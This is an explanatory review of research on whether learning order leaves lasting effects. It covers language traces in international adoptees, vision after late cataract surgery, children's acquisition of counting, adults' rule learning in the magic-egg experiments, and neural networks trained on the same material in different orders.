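Norrman, Bylund and Thierry (2021), in *Irreversible specialization for speech perception in early international adoptees*, looked for a more automatic response. They recruited 19 adults who had moved from China to Sweden between the ages of 5 and 48 months. Participants watched a silent comedy while a syllable repeated in their earphones, and occasionally its tone or vowel changed. The tone change distinguishes words in Chinese but not in Swedish, and the vowel change does the reverse. An unexpected sound produces an electrical response in the brain even when the listener is not paying attention. In the adoptees this response was larger for tones than for vowels, with an effect size of 0.64 standard deviations. The effect was 1.09 in native Chinese speakers and 0.22 in native Swedes, which was not reliably different from zero. The adoptees differed significantly from both groups.

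The difference therefore remained after more than 15 years of Swedish, but calling it "irreversible" is a strong claim, because nobody tried to reverse it. Some of the adoptees had also visited China briefly or had Chinese lessons in their first years at school.

A team at McGill University has since reported a difference in brain anatomy. *The hidden architecture of forgotten first languages in the human brain* (Petrova, 2026) describes the team's scans of 36 people who had left China for French-speaking families between the ages of three months and two years. The adoptees' main language pathways resembled those of Mandarin speakers and were more evenly balanced between the two sides of the brain than those of people who had never learned a tonal language. But the adoptees and the Mandarin speakers were of Asian descent and most of the others were white, so ancestry may have contributed.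 Earlier studies found the same pattern in white adults who had learned a tonal language. That makes experience a likelier cause than ancestry, but it also suggests that the experience need not come early.

### Relearning Korean consonants

The clearest evidence that early input can affect later learning comes from the Netherlands. Choi, Broersma and Cutler compared 29 adults adopted from Korea with 29 Dutch controls, many of them the adoptees' siblings or partners. Fourteen of the adoptees had left Korea at 3 to 5 months, before tuning is complete. The other 15 left between 17 months and nearly six years, and the oldest may already have been speaking in sentences. None of the participants knew Korean.

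Over 10 to 12 days, everyone did 13 training sessions in which they heard nonsense words, chose which of the three Korean consonants each began with, and learned whether they were right. Choi and colleagues' supplement gives the scores for the consonants used in training. Guessing would average 33.3%, and native Koreans averaged 96%.

| | Before training | Midway | End |
|---|---|---|---|
| Adoptees | 38.5% | 50.6% | 53.4% |
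| Dutch controls | 38.3% | 43.7% | 49.7% |
| Difference (percentage points) | 0.2 | 6.9 | 3.7 |

The adoptees learned faster at first. Judging by the published standard errors, they led by about half a standard deviation midway through training and a quarter at the end. By then the controls had almost reached the adoptees' midway score, so a childhood start in Korean helped about as much as a little under a week of practice. The adoptees also did better on similar, untrained consonants, so they had learned more than the training sounds.

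The adoptees included more women than the controls did (21 against 16), and women and younger people tended to do better. Among women alone, accuracy rose by 8.2 percentage points for the adoptees and 2.4 for the controls by the midway test, but the difference was not quite significant across participants (p = .083). In the younger half of each group, the adoptees gained 10.2 points and the controls 1.5, a clear difference. Sex and age therefore seem unlikely to explain all of the adoptees' advantage.

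Korean adoptees seem to have retained something specific to Korean rather than a general talent for foreign sounds. In *Phonetic learning is not enhanced by sequential exposure*, Korean adoptees in the Netherlands were no better than Dutch controls at learning a Japanese sound distinction they had never heard.

The evidence from pronunciation is weaker. After the training, Korean listeners recognised the adoptees' attempts at the consonants more often than the controls'. The difference was reliable across listeners but not across speakers, so a few good speakers may account for it.

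The length of childhood exposure made no detectable difference. The adoptees who left at 3 to 5 months had as large an advantage in learning to hear the consonants as those who left later. Choi and colleagues conclude that infants are already learning the sound system of their language before six months, even though they can still distinguish foreign sounds. But each group had only about 15 people, so the study could have missed a moderate benefit of longer exposure.

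### Why the studies disagree

The findings conflict partly because of when researchers tested the adoptees. Before training, the Korean adoptees in the Netherlands scored almost exactly the same as the controls. If the researchers had stopped there, they would have concluded, as Pallier and colleagues did, that no trace remained.

The type of test also matters. In Choi, Broersma and Cutler (2015), *Enhanced processing of a lost language*, the adoptees who had learned to identify Korean consonants faster showed no advantage when they only had to judge whether two sounds were the same. The brain studies that found a trace used short sounds that differed in a single feature. Pallier and colleagues played whole sentences during their scans, which could make a small difference in the response to one feature hard to detect.

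Chang, Perrachione and Lim, in *Evidence for Preserved Phonetic Sensitivity to Lexical Tones in Chinese International Adoptees*, found a similar contrast within one group. Their nine adoptees in the United States distinguished Chinese tones better than English speakers and worse than Mandarin speakers, but showed no sign of automatically understanding Chinese words. However, six of the nine had encountered Mandarin again, and their scores on a Mandarin exam correlated strongly with how well they distinguished spoken tones (r = 0.78), so later lessons could explain much of that result.

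Age at adoption is a less promising explanation. Pallier and colleagues' adoptees in France had all heard Korean for at least three years, far longer than the Dutch adoptees who left Korea at 3 to 5 months. If a trace simply grew with exposure, it should have been easiest to find in the French group. Norrman and colleagues also found no link between age at adoption and the response to tones.

Zhou and Broersma (2014), however, found that Chinese children in Dutch families were no better than their Dutch peers at perceiving Chinese tones, either before or after training. So training does not always reveal an advantage, and researchers do not yet know when it will.

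Early differences mostly disappear from everyday behaviour. Choi and colleagues report that adoptees usually match children born in their new country within a year or two, and sometimes do better, while they start to lose words of their birth language within months. Some internal differences appear to last longer. In *Past experience shapes ongoing neural patterns for language*, Pierce, Chen and colleagues (2015) gave children a task that involved remembering French speech sounds. Children adopted from China before the age of three did as well as those who had only ever spoken French, but they also used brain regions associated with cognitive control.

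This is behavioural convergence without the same brain activity. The scans can show that children use different brain regions, but not whether they represent the sounds differently. Two people could process French vowels in different regions and still treat the same pairs of vowels as similar. The response to tones is better evidence at the informational level, since it shows that the adoptees' brains still register a distinction they don't need for Swedish. But the Swedes' brains also responded to the tone change, so the groups differ in emphasis rather than in whether they register it at all.

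### Sight that arrives late

Project Prakash, which began in 2005, finds children in India who were born with treatable blindness and provides surgery, often for cataracts. *Restoring Vision through “Project Prakash”* reports that the project had screened over 40,000 children and operated on more than 400 by 2013. Because the children gain sight at many ages, researchers can study how people learn to see long after infancy.

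One of the hardest skills is visual segmentation. Someone looking at a cow behind a fence has to work out that the brown patches between the posts are parts of one animal and that its shadow is not. Project Prakash followed a few newly sighted patients as they learned to do this. At first they could recognise simple shapes that stood apart, but they often failed when shapes overlapped. They also took patches of different colour or brightness for separate objects. They did much better when the objects moved, and months later they could also separate many objects in still pictures.

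Motion may have taught the patients to pick out objects in still images. When a cow walks, its brown patches move together, and a viewer can infer that they probably belong to one thing. The viewer can then notice that the patches also share a colour and that their edges line up, and those cues remain when the cow stands still. An infant who knows "mummy" can similarly use it to find the edges of the words around it. But the patients also had months of ordinary practice at seeing, so their improvement does not prove that motion taught them.

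Adults who have been blind from birth can learn to segment scenes through hearing. In *‘Visual’ parsing can be taught quickly without visual experience during critical periods*, Reich and Amedi (2015) trained people blind from birth to use a device that turns images into sound. After about 70 hours, the participants could separate both flat and three-dimensional objects. This does not mean that the adult brain can learn to segment scenes equally well by sight, and Reich and Amedi describe segmentation as highly impaired in patients who have regained sight.

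Other difficulties seem more persistent, particularly with faces. *Head turning is an effective cue for gaze following* describes a study of 23 children treated for cataracts they were born with. The children had to touch a balloon on one side of a screen after seeing a man look left or right. Children with normal sight were quicker when the man had looked towards the balloon, even when the researchers blurred the picture to match the treated children's eyesight. The treated children were no quicker, although they could see his eyes well enough. The researchers suggested that the ability to follow another person's gaze may have to develop early, or may develop slowly after a late start.

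*Plasticity of the Dorsal "Spatial" Stream in Visually Deprived Individuals* reviews the cases of two men. One lost his sight at ten months and regained it about fifty years later. The other lost his at three and regained it at 46. Both could recognise colours and simple shapes but had great trouble with faces, everyday objects and depth. Seven years after treatment, the second man's sight was still too poor to rely on, and his brain responded far less than normal to faces and objects.

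Poor eyesight can itself make faces and crowded scenes harder to learn. *Scholastic status of congenitally blind children following sight surgery* notes that many Prakash children still had poor visual acuity after treatment, and that ordinary schools refused to admit several of them. Only comparisons like the one with blurred pictures can show whether children are failing to interpret images or failing to see them clearly.

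### Order of experience and age

Early experience could have a lasting effect for two reasons. What a child learns first may change how the child interprets whatever comes next. The order of experience would then matter because of what the learner already knows, and this could happen at any age. Alternatively, the young brain may be easier to change during a critical period, a stage of development when experience can shape the brain in ways that the same experience cannot later, or can only with much more difficulty. In that case, a late start would be harder even for a child who had learned nothing in the meantime.

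Researchers cannot separate these explanations by studying ordinary second-language learners, who have both an older brain and an earlier language. These learners also usually keep using their first language, and *First language interference without bilingualism* points out that the interaction between the two languages is a further complication. Adopted children stop using their first language, which removes that complication, but they still have both an older brain and an earlier language.

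The adoptees show that several months or even years of one language need not prevent a child from mastering another. Pallier and colleagues' results could be explained by the first language disappearing and freeing the brain to start again, but later evidence of surviving traces makes that less likely. Norrman and colleagues found that adoptees who responded strongly to Chinese tones also tended to respond strongly to Swedish vowels, and they argue from this that the old language does not interfere with the new one. But the same was true of the native Chinese and Swedish speakers. Some people may produce larger electrical responses to any change in sound, which would hide competition between the two languages.

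The cataract patients come closer to isolating the effect of age, because they had little or no earlier visual learning to interfere. Their lasting difficulties therefore look more like the result of a critical period than of learning things in the wrong order. But they had also spent years relying on touch and hearing, and long deprivation may damage the visual system as well as delay its development. Hassett, Hölig and colleagues at the University of Hamburg reported in 2026 that the brain's wiring recovers considerably after such patients gain sight, but that some impairment remains.

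Neither case is a clean test of path dependence. The adoptees, for example, heard Korean or Chinese and the controls did not. A group of children who heard Dutch first and Korean later would have heard the same languages as the Korean adoptees, but at different ages. In childhood, changing the order of experiences always changes the age at which a child has each one. Experiments on adults can vary the order alone, because adults who learn two things in a single afternoon are practically the same age for both.

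## Adults who build one concept out of another

When adults hear two artificial languages in a row, the first makes the second harder to learn but does not become part of it. But many concepts do contain earlier ones. Someone who thinks of speed as distance divided by time must already have the ideas of distance, time and division. Someone who lacks one of these ideas may not learn this concept of speed by watching more cars.

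In *Bootstrapping & the origin of concepts*, the psychologist Susan Carey (2004) uses "bootstrapping" for an especially difficult kind of learning, in which learners end up with concepts of a different kind from those they started with. Lifting yourself by your own bootstraps is impossible, and Carey keeps the metaphor partly because many people have argued that this kind of learning is impossible too.

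### How children reach the counting numbers

Carey's main example is counting. *Précis of The Origin of Concepts* (Carey, 2011) describes two ways infants deal with quantity. They can keep track of individual objects, but only three or four at a time. They can also estimate the size of a larger group, but too roughly to distinguish 10 things from 11, so neither ability lets a child think of exactly seven.

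Middle-class American children can recite the number words shortly after their second birthday. At first, "one, two, three, four" means no more to them than "a, b, c, d". They then learn what "one" means, and take every other number word to mean something like "some". Seven to nine months later they work out "two", and after that "three" and "four". Psychologists call children at this stage subset-knowers, because they understand only some of the number words they can recite. A child who understands "two" but not "five" cannot put together five things when asked, even if they can count past five aloud.

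Children grasp how counting works for all the words on the list about a year and a half to two years after learning to recite it. In Carey's account, they connect two things they had learned separately, the order of the words and the sizes of the smallest sets. The steps from "one" to "two" and from "two" to "three" each correspond to adding one object. The child concludes that the same holds further along the list, so "six" must mean one more than "five". Carey calls this Quinian bootstrapping, after the philosopher W. V. O. Quine. The memorised list serves as a placeholder structure, a set of symbols that the child can put in order before knowing what they mean.

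### Fodor's objection

The philosopher Jerry Fodor argued that nobody can learn a fundamentally new concept. Carey (2014), in *On Learning New Primitives in the Language of Thought*, sets out the argument in three premises:

1. All learning consists of testing hypotheses.
2. A learner can state a hypothesis only with concepts the learner already has, or with logical combinations of them.
3. Most concepts that we express with a single simple word, such as "dog", are not combinations of other concepts.

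Fodor argued that a child can learn what "dog" means only by testing the hypothesis that it means *dog*, which requires already having the concept. He concluded that nearly all such concepts must be innate.

Carey accepts the third premise but rejects the other two. One counterexample is the indigo bunting, a bird that migrates by the stars. Young buntings learn which way is north from the point around which the night sky turns. In planetarium experiments, researchers made the sky turn around a different point, and the birds later set their course by that one. Carey argues that the birds have a mechanism that computes one answer from what they see, rather than choosing among hypotheses about where north is.

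The bunting example shows that some learning is not hypothesis testing, but it is very different from learning to count. The bird has an innate use for the direction it learns, while a child has no innate use for "seven". Carey answers that the placeholder list supplies the missing structure. The child first learns how the symbols relate to one another and later gives them meanings.

Children could still have built the counting numbers from concepts they already had. *Bootstrapping in a language of thought* (Piantadosi, Tenenbaum and Goodman, 2012) presents a computer model that does this. Carey describes the model as starting with the list of number words, concepts for sets of one to four things, and a full set of logical operations, including recursion, which lets a procedure call itself. After evaluating more than 11,000 hypotheses, the model learned to count to ten, passing through much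 the same stages as children.

Carey objects that these materials could express the counting numbers from the start, so the model only had to find the right combination. But Carey concedes that if small children have such powerful logic, learning to count would not increase what they can express. The dispute therefore depends partly on whether they have it, which nobody has shown.

In a more recent model, each stage depends on the one before. Das, Cheyette and colleagues (2026), in *One is a dot, two is a pair, three is a trend*, point out that a child who understands "three" can compare two steps along the list, from "one" to "two" and from "two" to "three", whereas a child who understands only "two" has a single step and no pattern to notice. This would explain why children do not grasp the whole system straight after learning "two". It would also explain the experimental finding that extra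 practice with small numbers helps children grasp the system sooner, even if they already know what those words mean. Under the 2012 model, such practice should not help.

Das and colleagues present their model as an answer to Fodor. The model can invent a new system of symbols when it finds a pattern in the old one. But a defender of Fodor could reply that the general machinery for inventing such systems must already have been able to express them. The model is also a prototype that chooses among only 75 possible sets of meanings.

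Children who learn the first few number words at different speeds can still arrive at the same counting numbers, even if each stage of learning depends on the last. Slovenian has a grammatical form for exactly two things, and children who learn Slovenian understand "two" earlier than children who learn English. According to Das and colleagues, they do not get the same head start in understanding how counting works.

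Learning the counting numbers may then make fractions harder to learn. Carey reports that children at first interpret lessons on fractions in terms of whole numbers, and that half of the students who take the SAT, an American college entrance exam, do not understand fractions and decimals. A typical mistake is to add the tops and bottoms separately, so that ½ + ⅓ becomes ⅖. This looks like lock-in, though fractions may simply be hard. To show that whole numbers cause the trouble, researchers would need to compare these students with others who had learned fractions first.

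### A magic egg and a stick

Adults can learn a small new concept in either order within a few minutes. In *A model of conceptual bootstrapping in human cognition*, Zhao, Lucas and Bramley (2024) used this to test whether order affects which concept people build, in four online experiments with 570 people in total. Fodor's objection does not arise here because the participants could already multiply and subtract, and only had to find the right combination of the two.

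Participants watched a "magic egg" with stripes and spots bump into a stick made of segments, which then changed length. The rule was

new length = stripes × old length − spots

so an egg with two stripes and one spot would turn a stick of three segments into one of five.

Each person saw three examples, wrote down a guess about the rule, and predicted what would happen with eight new pairs of eggs and sticks. Then they saw three more examples, with the first three still on the screen, wrote a new guess to explain all six, and made predictions for the same eight pairs again. Some participants saw the simpler set of three first (the "construct" order), and others saw it second (the "deconstruct" order). The following examples are made up, but they follow the rule and show how the two sets differed.

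| Set | Egg | Old length | New length |
|---|---|---|---|
| Simple | 1 stripe, no spots | 3 | 3 |
| Simple | 2 stripes, no spots | 2 | 4 |
| Simple | 3 stripes, no spots | 1 | 3 |
| Mixed | 1 stripe, 2 spots | 3 | 1 |
| Mixed | 2 stripes, 2 spots | 2 | 2 |
| Mixed | 3 stripes, 1 spot | 1 | 2 |

Someone who starts with the simple set may notice that the stripes multiply the stick's length. In the mixed set, the stick is always shorter than multiplication alone predicts by the number of spots, which gives the full rule. But the simple set misled some participants, who decided that an egg with two or more stripes adds two segments. That rule fits all three simple examples in the table.

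Someone who starts with the mixed set faces a harder problem. In the table, the stick grows when the egg has more stripes than spots, shrinks when it has more spots, and stays the same when the numbers are equal. Participants wrote rules much like this one. The first simple example contradicts the rule, because an egg with one stripe and no spots leaves the stick unchanged. The learner can then give up the rule or add an exception.

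### A library of stored pieces

Zhao and colleagues explain the effect of order with a model that builds rules from a starting set of primitives: the number of stripes, the number of spots, the length of the stick, the integers from 0 to 3, and the operations of addition, subtraction and multiplication. A grammar specifies how the primitives can combine and gives each possible rule a prior probability. The model rejects any rule that doesn't reproduce every example exactly.

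Since expressions can contain other expressions, there are infinitely many possible rules. In a simplified count, the seven quantities and three operations give 7 × 3 × 7 = 147 expressions with one operation. There are 6,174 ways to add a second operation to one of these, including some duplicates. The correct rule has two operations, so a learner who tries only rules with one operation will never find it.

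The model can get around this limit by storing useful expressions in a library. If it has stored "stripes × length" as a single piece, it has eight quantities to combine, which give 8 × 3 × 8 = 192 expressions with one operation. One of these is the full rule, "(stripes × length) − spots", which the learner can now reach in one step.

This kind of grammar is called an adaptor grammar, and it makes a stored piece more likely to reappear the more often it has been useful. Zhao, Bramley and Lucas (2022), in *Powering up causal generalization*, an earlier report on the first experiment, give the formulas. Whenever the model needs an expression of a certain type, it either builds a new one or takes one from the library, with probabilities

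P(build) = (α + Nd) / (α + n)

P(take piece z, if not building) = (M − d) / (n − Nd)

Here n is the total number of stored entries of that type, N is the number of different pieces among them, and M is how many times the library contains z. The constants α and d control how readily the model builds new expressions. Suppose α is 1, d is 0.2, and the library holds "stripes × length" four times and one other piece once. The model then builds something new 23% of the time and reuses "stripes × length" 63% of the time. Once a piece is in the library, its complexity doesn't affect how likely the model is to reuse it.

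The model learns in rounds. In each round, it searches for rules that fit the examples and adds up to three successful ones, along with their parts, to the library it uses in the next search. It does this with the first three examples and then with all six. The version that best matched people's answers did only two rounds at each stage and was about 400 times less likely to search two levels deep than one.

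A Bayesian learner with no limit on search should reach the same conclusion from the same six examples in either order. The limited model checks only a few rules, which depend on its library, and the library depends on the order of the examples. The library is likely to contain the multiplication after the simple examples, but it may contain nothing useful after the mixed ones, and the model may then fail to find a rule for all six.

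The researchers also tested models without a library. In the 2022 report, a model that could search two levels deep did better than people did when the mixed examples came first, because it could find the full rule directly. A model that could search only one level deep could not build up to the rule, even in the helpful order. A model needed both the limited search and the library to match what people did.

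### What people concluded

The first two experiments compared the two orders. The second swapped the roles of stripes and spots, and the results below combine both experiments.

| | Simple examples first | Mixed examples first |
|---|---|---|
| Gave a complicated description after three examples | 31.7% | 89% |
| Stated the correct rule after all six | 37.8% | 6% |
| Predictions that matched the rule after all six | 44.7% | 22.6% |

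People could choose any final length from 0 to 16 segments, so guessing would match the rule about 6% of the time. The two groups' predictions differed by 22 percentage points, with a 95% confidence interval of roughly 13 to 31 points, estimated from the published standard deviations. The researchers assigned people to the groups at random, and both groups had the same six examples in front of them by the end, so the order of the examples had a large and systematic effect on what people concluded.

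The 2022 report gave a larger contrast for the first experiment alone, 39.3% against 0%. In the combined results, 6% of people still stated the full rule after the harder start. Even with the helpful order, most people did not state it.

The written guesses fit the idea that people reuse earlier discoveries. In the helpful order, about 40% of people wrote after three examples that one feature multiplies the length, and 79% of these people later stated the full rule. They account for about five in six of the group's successes. Some of them may have been better at puzzles, which would help at both stages. But ability cannot explain the difference between the orders, because people were assigned to them at random.

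In the other group, half of those who began with a complicated description kept it or made it more complicated after seeing the simple examples. Zhao and colleagues compare this to a garden-path sentence, whose first words suggest the wrong reading. The participants did not seem to give up quickly. They spent longer on the whole task than the helpful-order group in the first experiment (11.2 minutes against 8.8) and about as long in the second, although they rated it harder. The published times do not show how long they spent on the second stage, so some may have lost interest by then.

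Part of the difference may come from which examples people saw last. About a quarter of the participants who started with the mixed examples ended by saying only that one feature multiplies the length. That rule explains the three simple examples they had just seen but not the earlier ones. Someone in the helpful order who focused on the latest examples would be looking at the mixed set, which requires the full rule. The instructions asked people to explain all six examples, but the experiment didn't end with the same phase for everyone, so it can't rule out a recency effect.

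The library model matched people's predictions better than all the alternatives, including a Bayesian model without a library and several statistical methods that predict without stating a rule. The best version also allowed for people reviewing the examples in reverse order. This is good evidence for some form of storage and reuse, but the comparison did not include a model of someone who sticks to a first guess or attends mostly to the latest examples.

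### When two rules fit equally well

Zhao and colleagues also asked whether order could lead people to one of two equally good rules. In the "combine" condition, people first saw the simple examples and then three eggs with exactly one stripe and varying numbers of spots. Two rules fit all of these examples:

- **Multiply first:** (stripes × length) − spots
- **Subtract first:** stripes × (length − spots)

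The two rules give the same result when an egg has one stripe, because multiplying by one changes nothing, or when it has no spots, because there is nothing to subtract. They give different results when an egg has several stripes and some spots. If an egg with three stripes and two spots hits a stick of four segments, the new length is 10 under the first rule (4 × 3 − 2) and 6 under the second ((4 − 2) × 3).

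Someone who has stored "stripes × length" should find the first rule more easily, by subtracting the spots from the stored piece. In the first two experiments, 26 of the 106 people in this condition stated the first rule and only one stated the second. The first rule fit the examples no better than the second, so only a new case could distinguish them.

However, people may instead have preferred the first rule because it treats stripes and spots as separate effects that can be added together, and because it follows the school convention of multiplying before subtracting. The third and fourth experiments tested this with a "flip" condition, which showed the one-stripe examples first. In that condition, a learner who stores "length − spots" and then discovers multiplication should prefer the subtract-first rule.

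The change of order made the multiply-first rule less common but did not make the subtract-first rule dominant. Of the 126 people in the flip condition, 11 (8.7%) stated the multiply-first rule and five (4%) the subtract-first rule. In the combine condition of the same experiments, 29 of 114 (25.4%) stated the multiply-first rule. These counts are calculated from the article's percentages. The article elsewhere gives 16.7% for the flip condition, but that figure is 40 out of 240, which combines the correct answers from both conditions.

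The mix-up matters because the article uses the larger figure to argue that people in the flip condition clearly preferred the multiply-first rule. A 40-to-5 split would show a clear preference, but an 11-to-5 split could easily be due to chance. More predictions matched the multiply-first rule (35.2%) than the other rule (28.8%), but this difference is also inconclusive.

The effect of order on predictions is also less certain here than in the first two experiments. People in the combine condition matched the multiply-first rule 44% of the time, 8.8 percentage points more than those in the flip condition. The difference is highly significant in the published test, which treats each person's eight predictions as independent. Counting each person once gives a 95% confidence interval for the difference of about −1 to 19 points. The written rules are stronger evidence that order mattered.

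Zhao and colleagues conclude that a preference for adding separate effects competes with the order of the examples. This is plausible, because order alone should have produced a strong preference for subtracting first in the flip condition. The conclusion also fits people's confidence, which rose between the two stages in the combine condition, although the new examples did not show how to combine the two effects, and fell in the flip condition. A preference that people already have can thus make learners more alike even when they see the evidence in different orders.

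### Going back over the evidence

Participants could scroll back to earlier examples at any time. Someone who saw the mixed examples first could therefore set them aside, work through the simple ones, and return. In the flip condition, someone who expected to multiply first could do the same. Although the experiments controlled the order of presentation, participants partly chose the order in which they thought about the examples. The difference between the groups might have been larger if they had been unable to go back.

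People could reread all six examples on the screen, so forgetting the earlier ones cannot explain the failures. In *Constructing Deep Concepts through Shallow Search*, Zhao, Lucas and Bramley (2024) later summarize such failures as learning traps and write that unsuitable concepts are "hard to shake" once formed. The experiments support this over a session of about ten minutes, but nobody gave both groups a further set of the same examples or tested them again the next day, so it is unknown whether people who started with the mixed examples would have caught up. A hint to consider the stripes on their own might also have been enough for them to catch up, much as a warning that a second language was coming helped people learn it.

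## Neural networks taught the same things in a different order

Researchers can control a neural network's experience far more tightly than a person's. They can give two networks identical starting weights, teach them the same material in opposite orders, and record the activity of every unit. They can also keep training for much longer than the ten minutes or so people spent on the magic egg, repeating the final set of examples more than a hundred times.

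### An easy feature and a hard one

Lampinen, Chan and Hermann (2024), in *Learned feature representations are biased by complexity, learning order, position, and more*, trained small networks to report two features of a string of 32 bits (an appendix gives 64). If A, W, X, Y and Z are five of the bits, the features are

easy = A

hard = (W + X + Y + Z) mod 2

where "mod 2" means the remainder after dividing by 2. The hard feature is therefore 1 when the four bits sum to an odd number. Changing any one of them flips the answer, so no single bit gives a clue to it. The other bits are noise. The network has a separate output for each feature, and both count equally in training.

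The networks learned the easy feature almost at once and the hard one much later. By the end they output both correctly every time, even for strings they had never seen, so their outputs did not show that they represented the two features differently. Lampinen and colleagues then measured how much of the activity in the last layer before the outputs could be explained by each feature.

They call this measure variance explained. A linear regression predicts the activity of every unit in the layer from the value of one feature, and the measure is

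R² = 1 − (sum of squared prediction errors) / (sum of squared deviations from the mean activity)

Suppose a layer has only two units. The first outputs +3 or −3 depending on the easy feature, and the second outputs +1 or −1 depending on the hard one. Their variances are 9 and 1, so the easy feature explains 90% of the total variance and the hard feature 10%. A linear probe can still read both without error, because it can give the second unit a larger weight.

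The trained networks were similarly lopsided. *Representation biases* (Lampinen, Chan and colleagues, 2025), a follow-up on what the results mean for neuroscience, reports that the easy feature explained over 50% of the variance and the hard feature only about 5%. The easy feature's share kept growing long after the network had learned it, especially while performance on the hard feature was improving fastest. In one test, the researchers kept only the two directions in which activity varied most. The network's output was still perfectly accurate for the easy feature but no better than chance for the hard one, and accuracy on the hard feature didn't improve until they kept at least four directions.

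The network could use the hard feature even though it accounted for only a small share of the variance. When Lampinen and colleagues shifted the layer's activity along the direction associated with one feature, they could flip the network's answer for that feature without changing its answer for the other. The hard feature needed a smaller shift, as expected if its two values lie closer together.

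### Separating order from difficulty

When the order of training isn't controlled, a network learns the easy feature first, so that feature might dominate because it is easy or because it is learned first. To separate these explanations, Lampinen and colleagues trained some networks on both features together, some on the easy feature until they had mastered it and then on the hard one, and some in the reverse order. They averaged the results over ten seeds.

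Teaching the easy feature first made little difference, which is unsurprising because networks learn it first anyway. Teaching the hard feature first narrowed the gap in how much variance the two features explained, but the easy feature still explained more.

Part of the remaining gap arises because networks can compute a hard feature in several ways. In a simpler case, a network has to compute whether exactly one of two bits, X and Y, is 1. It could work out whether at least one bit is 1 and whether both are, then combine the results. Or it could look separately for "X without Y" and "Y without X". Both methods give the right answer, but they leave different intermediate results in the network. A regression that uses only the final answer will miss much of this activity.

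The researchers therefore ran a second analysis on a range of hard features. They gave each pattern of the relevant bits its own label (four bits have 16 patterns) and predicted the layer's activity from these labels. Any quantity that depends only on those bits is a weighted sum of the labels, so the analysis captures every encoding of the hard feature that doesn't also depend on other bits.

| Training | Hard feature measured by its answer alone | Hard feature measured by all patterns of its bits |
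|---|---|---|
| Both features together | Easy feature dominates | Easy feature still well ahead |
| Hard feature first | Easy feature dominates by less | No gap, or a slight lead for the hard feature |

The gap closed only when the network had learned the hard feature first and the analysis counted every way of encoding it. This broader measure counts any trace of the hard feature's input bits, including traces that the network may not use to produce its answer. Closing the gap on this measure therefore does not mean that the answer itself is as prominent as the easy feature.

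The effect of order here is systematic. In Lampinen and colleagues' experiment, teaching the hard feature first shifted that feature's average share over ten seeds in a particular direction. If the effect had been random, the share would have risen in some networks and fallen in others. But the experiment doesn't fully isolate order, because the networks kept training on the first feature while they learned the second, so whichever came first also got more training in total.

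The feature that a network learns first does not always dominate. The researchers also trained image networks to report the colour, texture and shape of an object. The networks learned colour fastest and shape slowest. Plain convolutional networks, a standard design for images, represented colour most strongly, while ResNets, which add shortcuts that let signals skip layers, represented shape most strongly. In another task, with three objects in each image and only two categories per property, the ResNets favoured colour and texture over shape. Learning order is one of several influences, and the design of the network can outweigh it.

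These differences in strength can affect what a system learns next. Lampinen and colleagues trained new classifiers on a finished network's representations, using labels that the easy and hard features predicted equally well. When both features were highly predictive, the classifiers relied mostly on the easy one. This is a possible mechanism for bootstrapping in networks, because the order of early lessons could affect which features a network uses for later concepts, even if its current answers are perfect. But the experiment varied how well the features predicted the label, not the order in which the network had learned them.

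### What unequal strength does to similarity scores

A weakly represented feature hardly affects CKA, because activity varies little along its direction. Suppose one network represents the easy feature with a variance of 50 and the hard feature with a variance of 5, and another represents only the easy feature. Their CKA is 0.995, close to a perfect match, even though the second network carries no information about the hard feature.

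Lampinen and colleagues used representational similarity analysis, a close relative of CKA, and found similar distortions in trained networks. They report in the follow-up that networks trained on both an easy and a hard feature looked very similar to networks trained only on the easy one and very different from those trained only on the hard one. Some networks trained on the same hard features even looked less like each other than like networks that computed only easy features. This makes sense if each network computes a hard feature in its own way.

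Two networks can therefore get a high similarity score even when one is missing an ability, or a low score even when they do the same job. The follow-up raises the possibility that much of the similarity researchers find between different models comes from the easiest features, which dominate every model. It also considers a more optimistic explanation, that real constraints push learners towards the same solutions.

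The same distortion complicates experiments on teaching order. Suppose that teaching the hard feature first only changed the two variances from 50 and 5 to 30 and 15. CKA between the two networks would be 0.93, yet a linear probe would still read both features perfectly from either one, as with the colour-and-shape networks. So if CKA falls when the order changes, the networks may still have learned the same features and differ only in how strongly they represent each one.

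### Digits in opposite orders

*Behavioral Convergence Without Representational Convergence* (Mutlu, 2026) comes closer to testing the effect of order alone. Two copies of a small convolutional network start with identical weights and train on MNIST, a standard collection of small images of handwritten digits. One learns the digits 0–4 for ten passes through the data and then 5–9 for ten passes, and the other learns 5–9 first.

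Both then train on the same 50,000 images, with 5,000 of each digit, in identical batches. Mutlu also clears the optimiser's running record of past gradients before this phase, so the record can't carry over any effect of the earlier order.

Mutlu compares the representations with a history score:

history score = 1 − (CKA at the second convolutional layer + CKA at the hidden layer before the output) / 2

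A score of 0 means the two networks match perfectly at both layers. Mutlu treated a pair as matched in behaviour at the first checkpoint where both networks were at least 97% accurate and their accuracies differed by no more than 0.2 percentage points. Sixteen of the 20 pairs met this standard within 10,000 updates, or about 26 passes through the common data.

| Comparison | Pairs | History score (95% interval) | Images on which the pair disagreed |
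|---|---|---|---|
| When accuracy first matched | 16 | 0.139 (0.127–0.153) | 3.1% |
| After 10,000 common updates | 20 | 0.153 (0.144–0.164) | 2.7% |
| After 50,000 common updates | 5 | 0.190 (0.161–0.219) | 2.9% |
| Rotated digits, when accuracy first matched | 5 | 0.162 (0.141–0.182) | 3.2% |

Scores for the matched pairs ranged from 0.103 to 0.212, so none came near a perfect match. Longer training didn't bring the representations together either. After 50,000 updates, or 128 passes through the common data, the networks in the longer experiment averaged 98.5% and 98.3% accuracy, but their history score was higher than at 10,000 updates. The score rose in four of the five pairs, with a p-value of .060 for the increase, and Mutlu doesn't claim that the difference generally grows with training.

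The rotated-digit experiment tested whether the result depended on teaching separate sets of digits. Both early phases contained all ten digits, upright in one and rotated by 90 degrees in the other, and the common phase mixed upright and rotated digits. The history score was about the same as before, so representations can differ even when both early phases have the same set of answers.

### What a probe can read from either network

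After 10,000 common updates, Mutlu trained new linear probes to identify the digits from each network's hidden layer. With 500 labelled images per digit, probes on the two networks in a pair differed in accuracy by an average of 0.09 percentage points. The 90% confidence interval ran from −0.04 to 0.22, well inside the half-point margin within which Mutlu had chosen to treat the networks as practically equivalent.

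The networks had therefore nearly converged at the informational level, at least for digit identity. Their accuracy had been nearly equal since early in the common phase, but they still differed clearly at the representational level. The probes tested only the distinction that both networks had trained to make, so they wouldn't detect it if one network encoded something else more clearly, such as the slant of a digit.

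With less labelled data, at 50 images per digit, probes did 0.58 percentage points better on the networks that had learned 0–4 first. Both groups of networks contained the digit information, but it seems to have been slightly easier to pick up in the group that learned 0–4 first.

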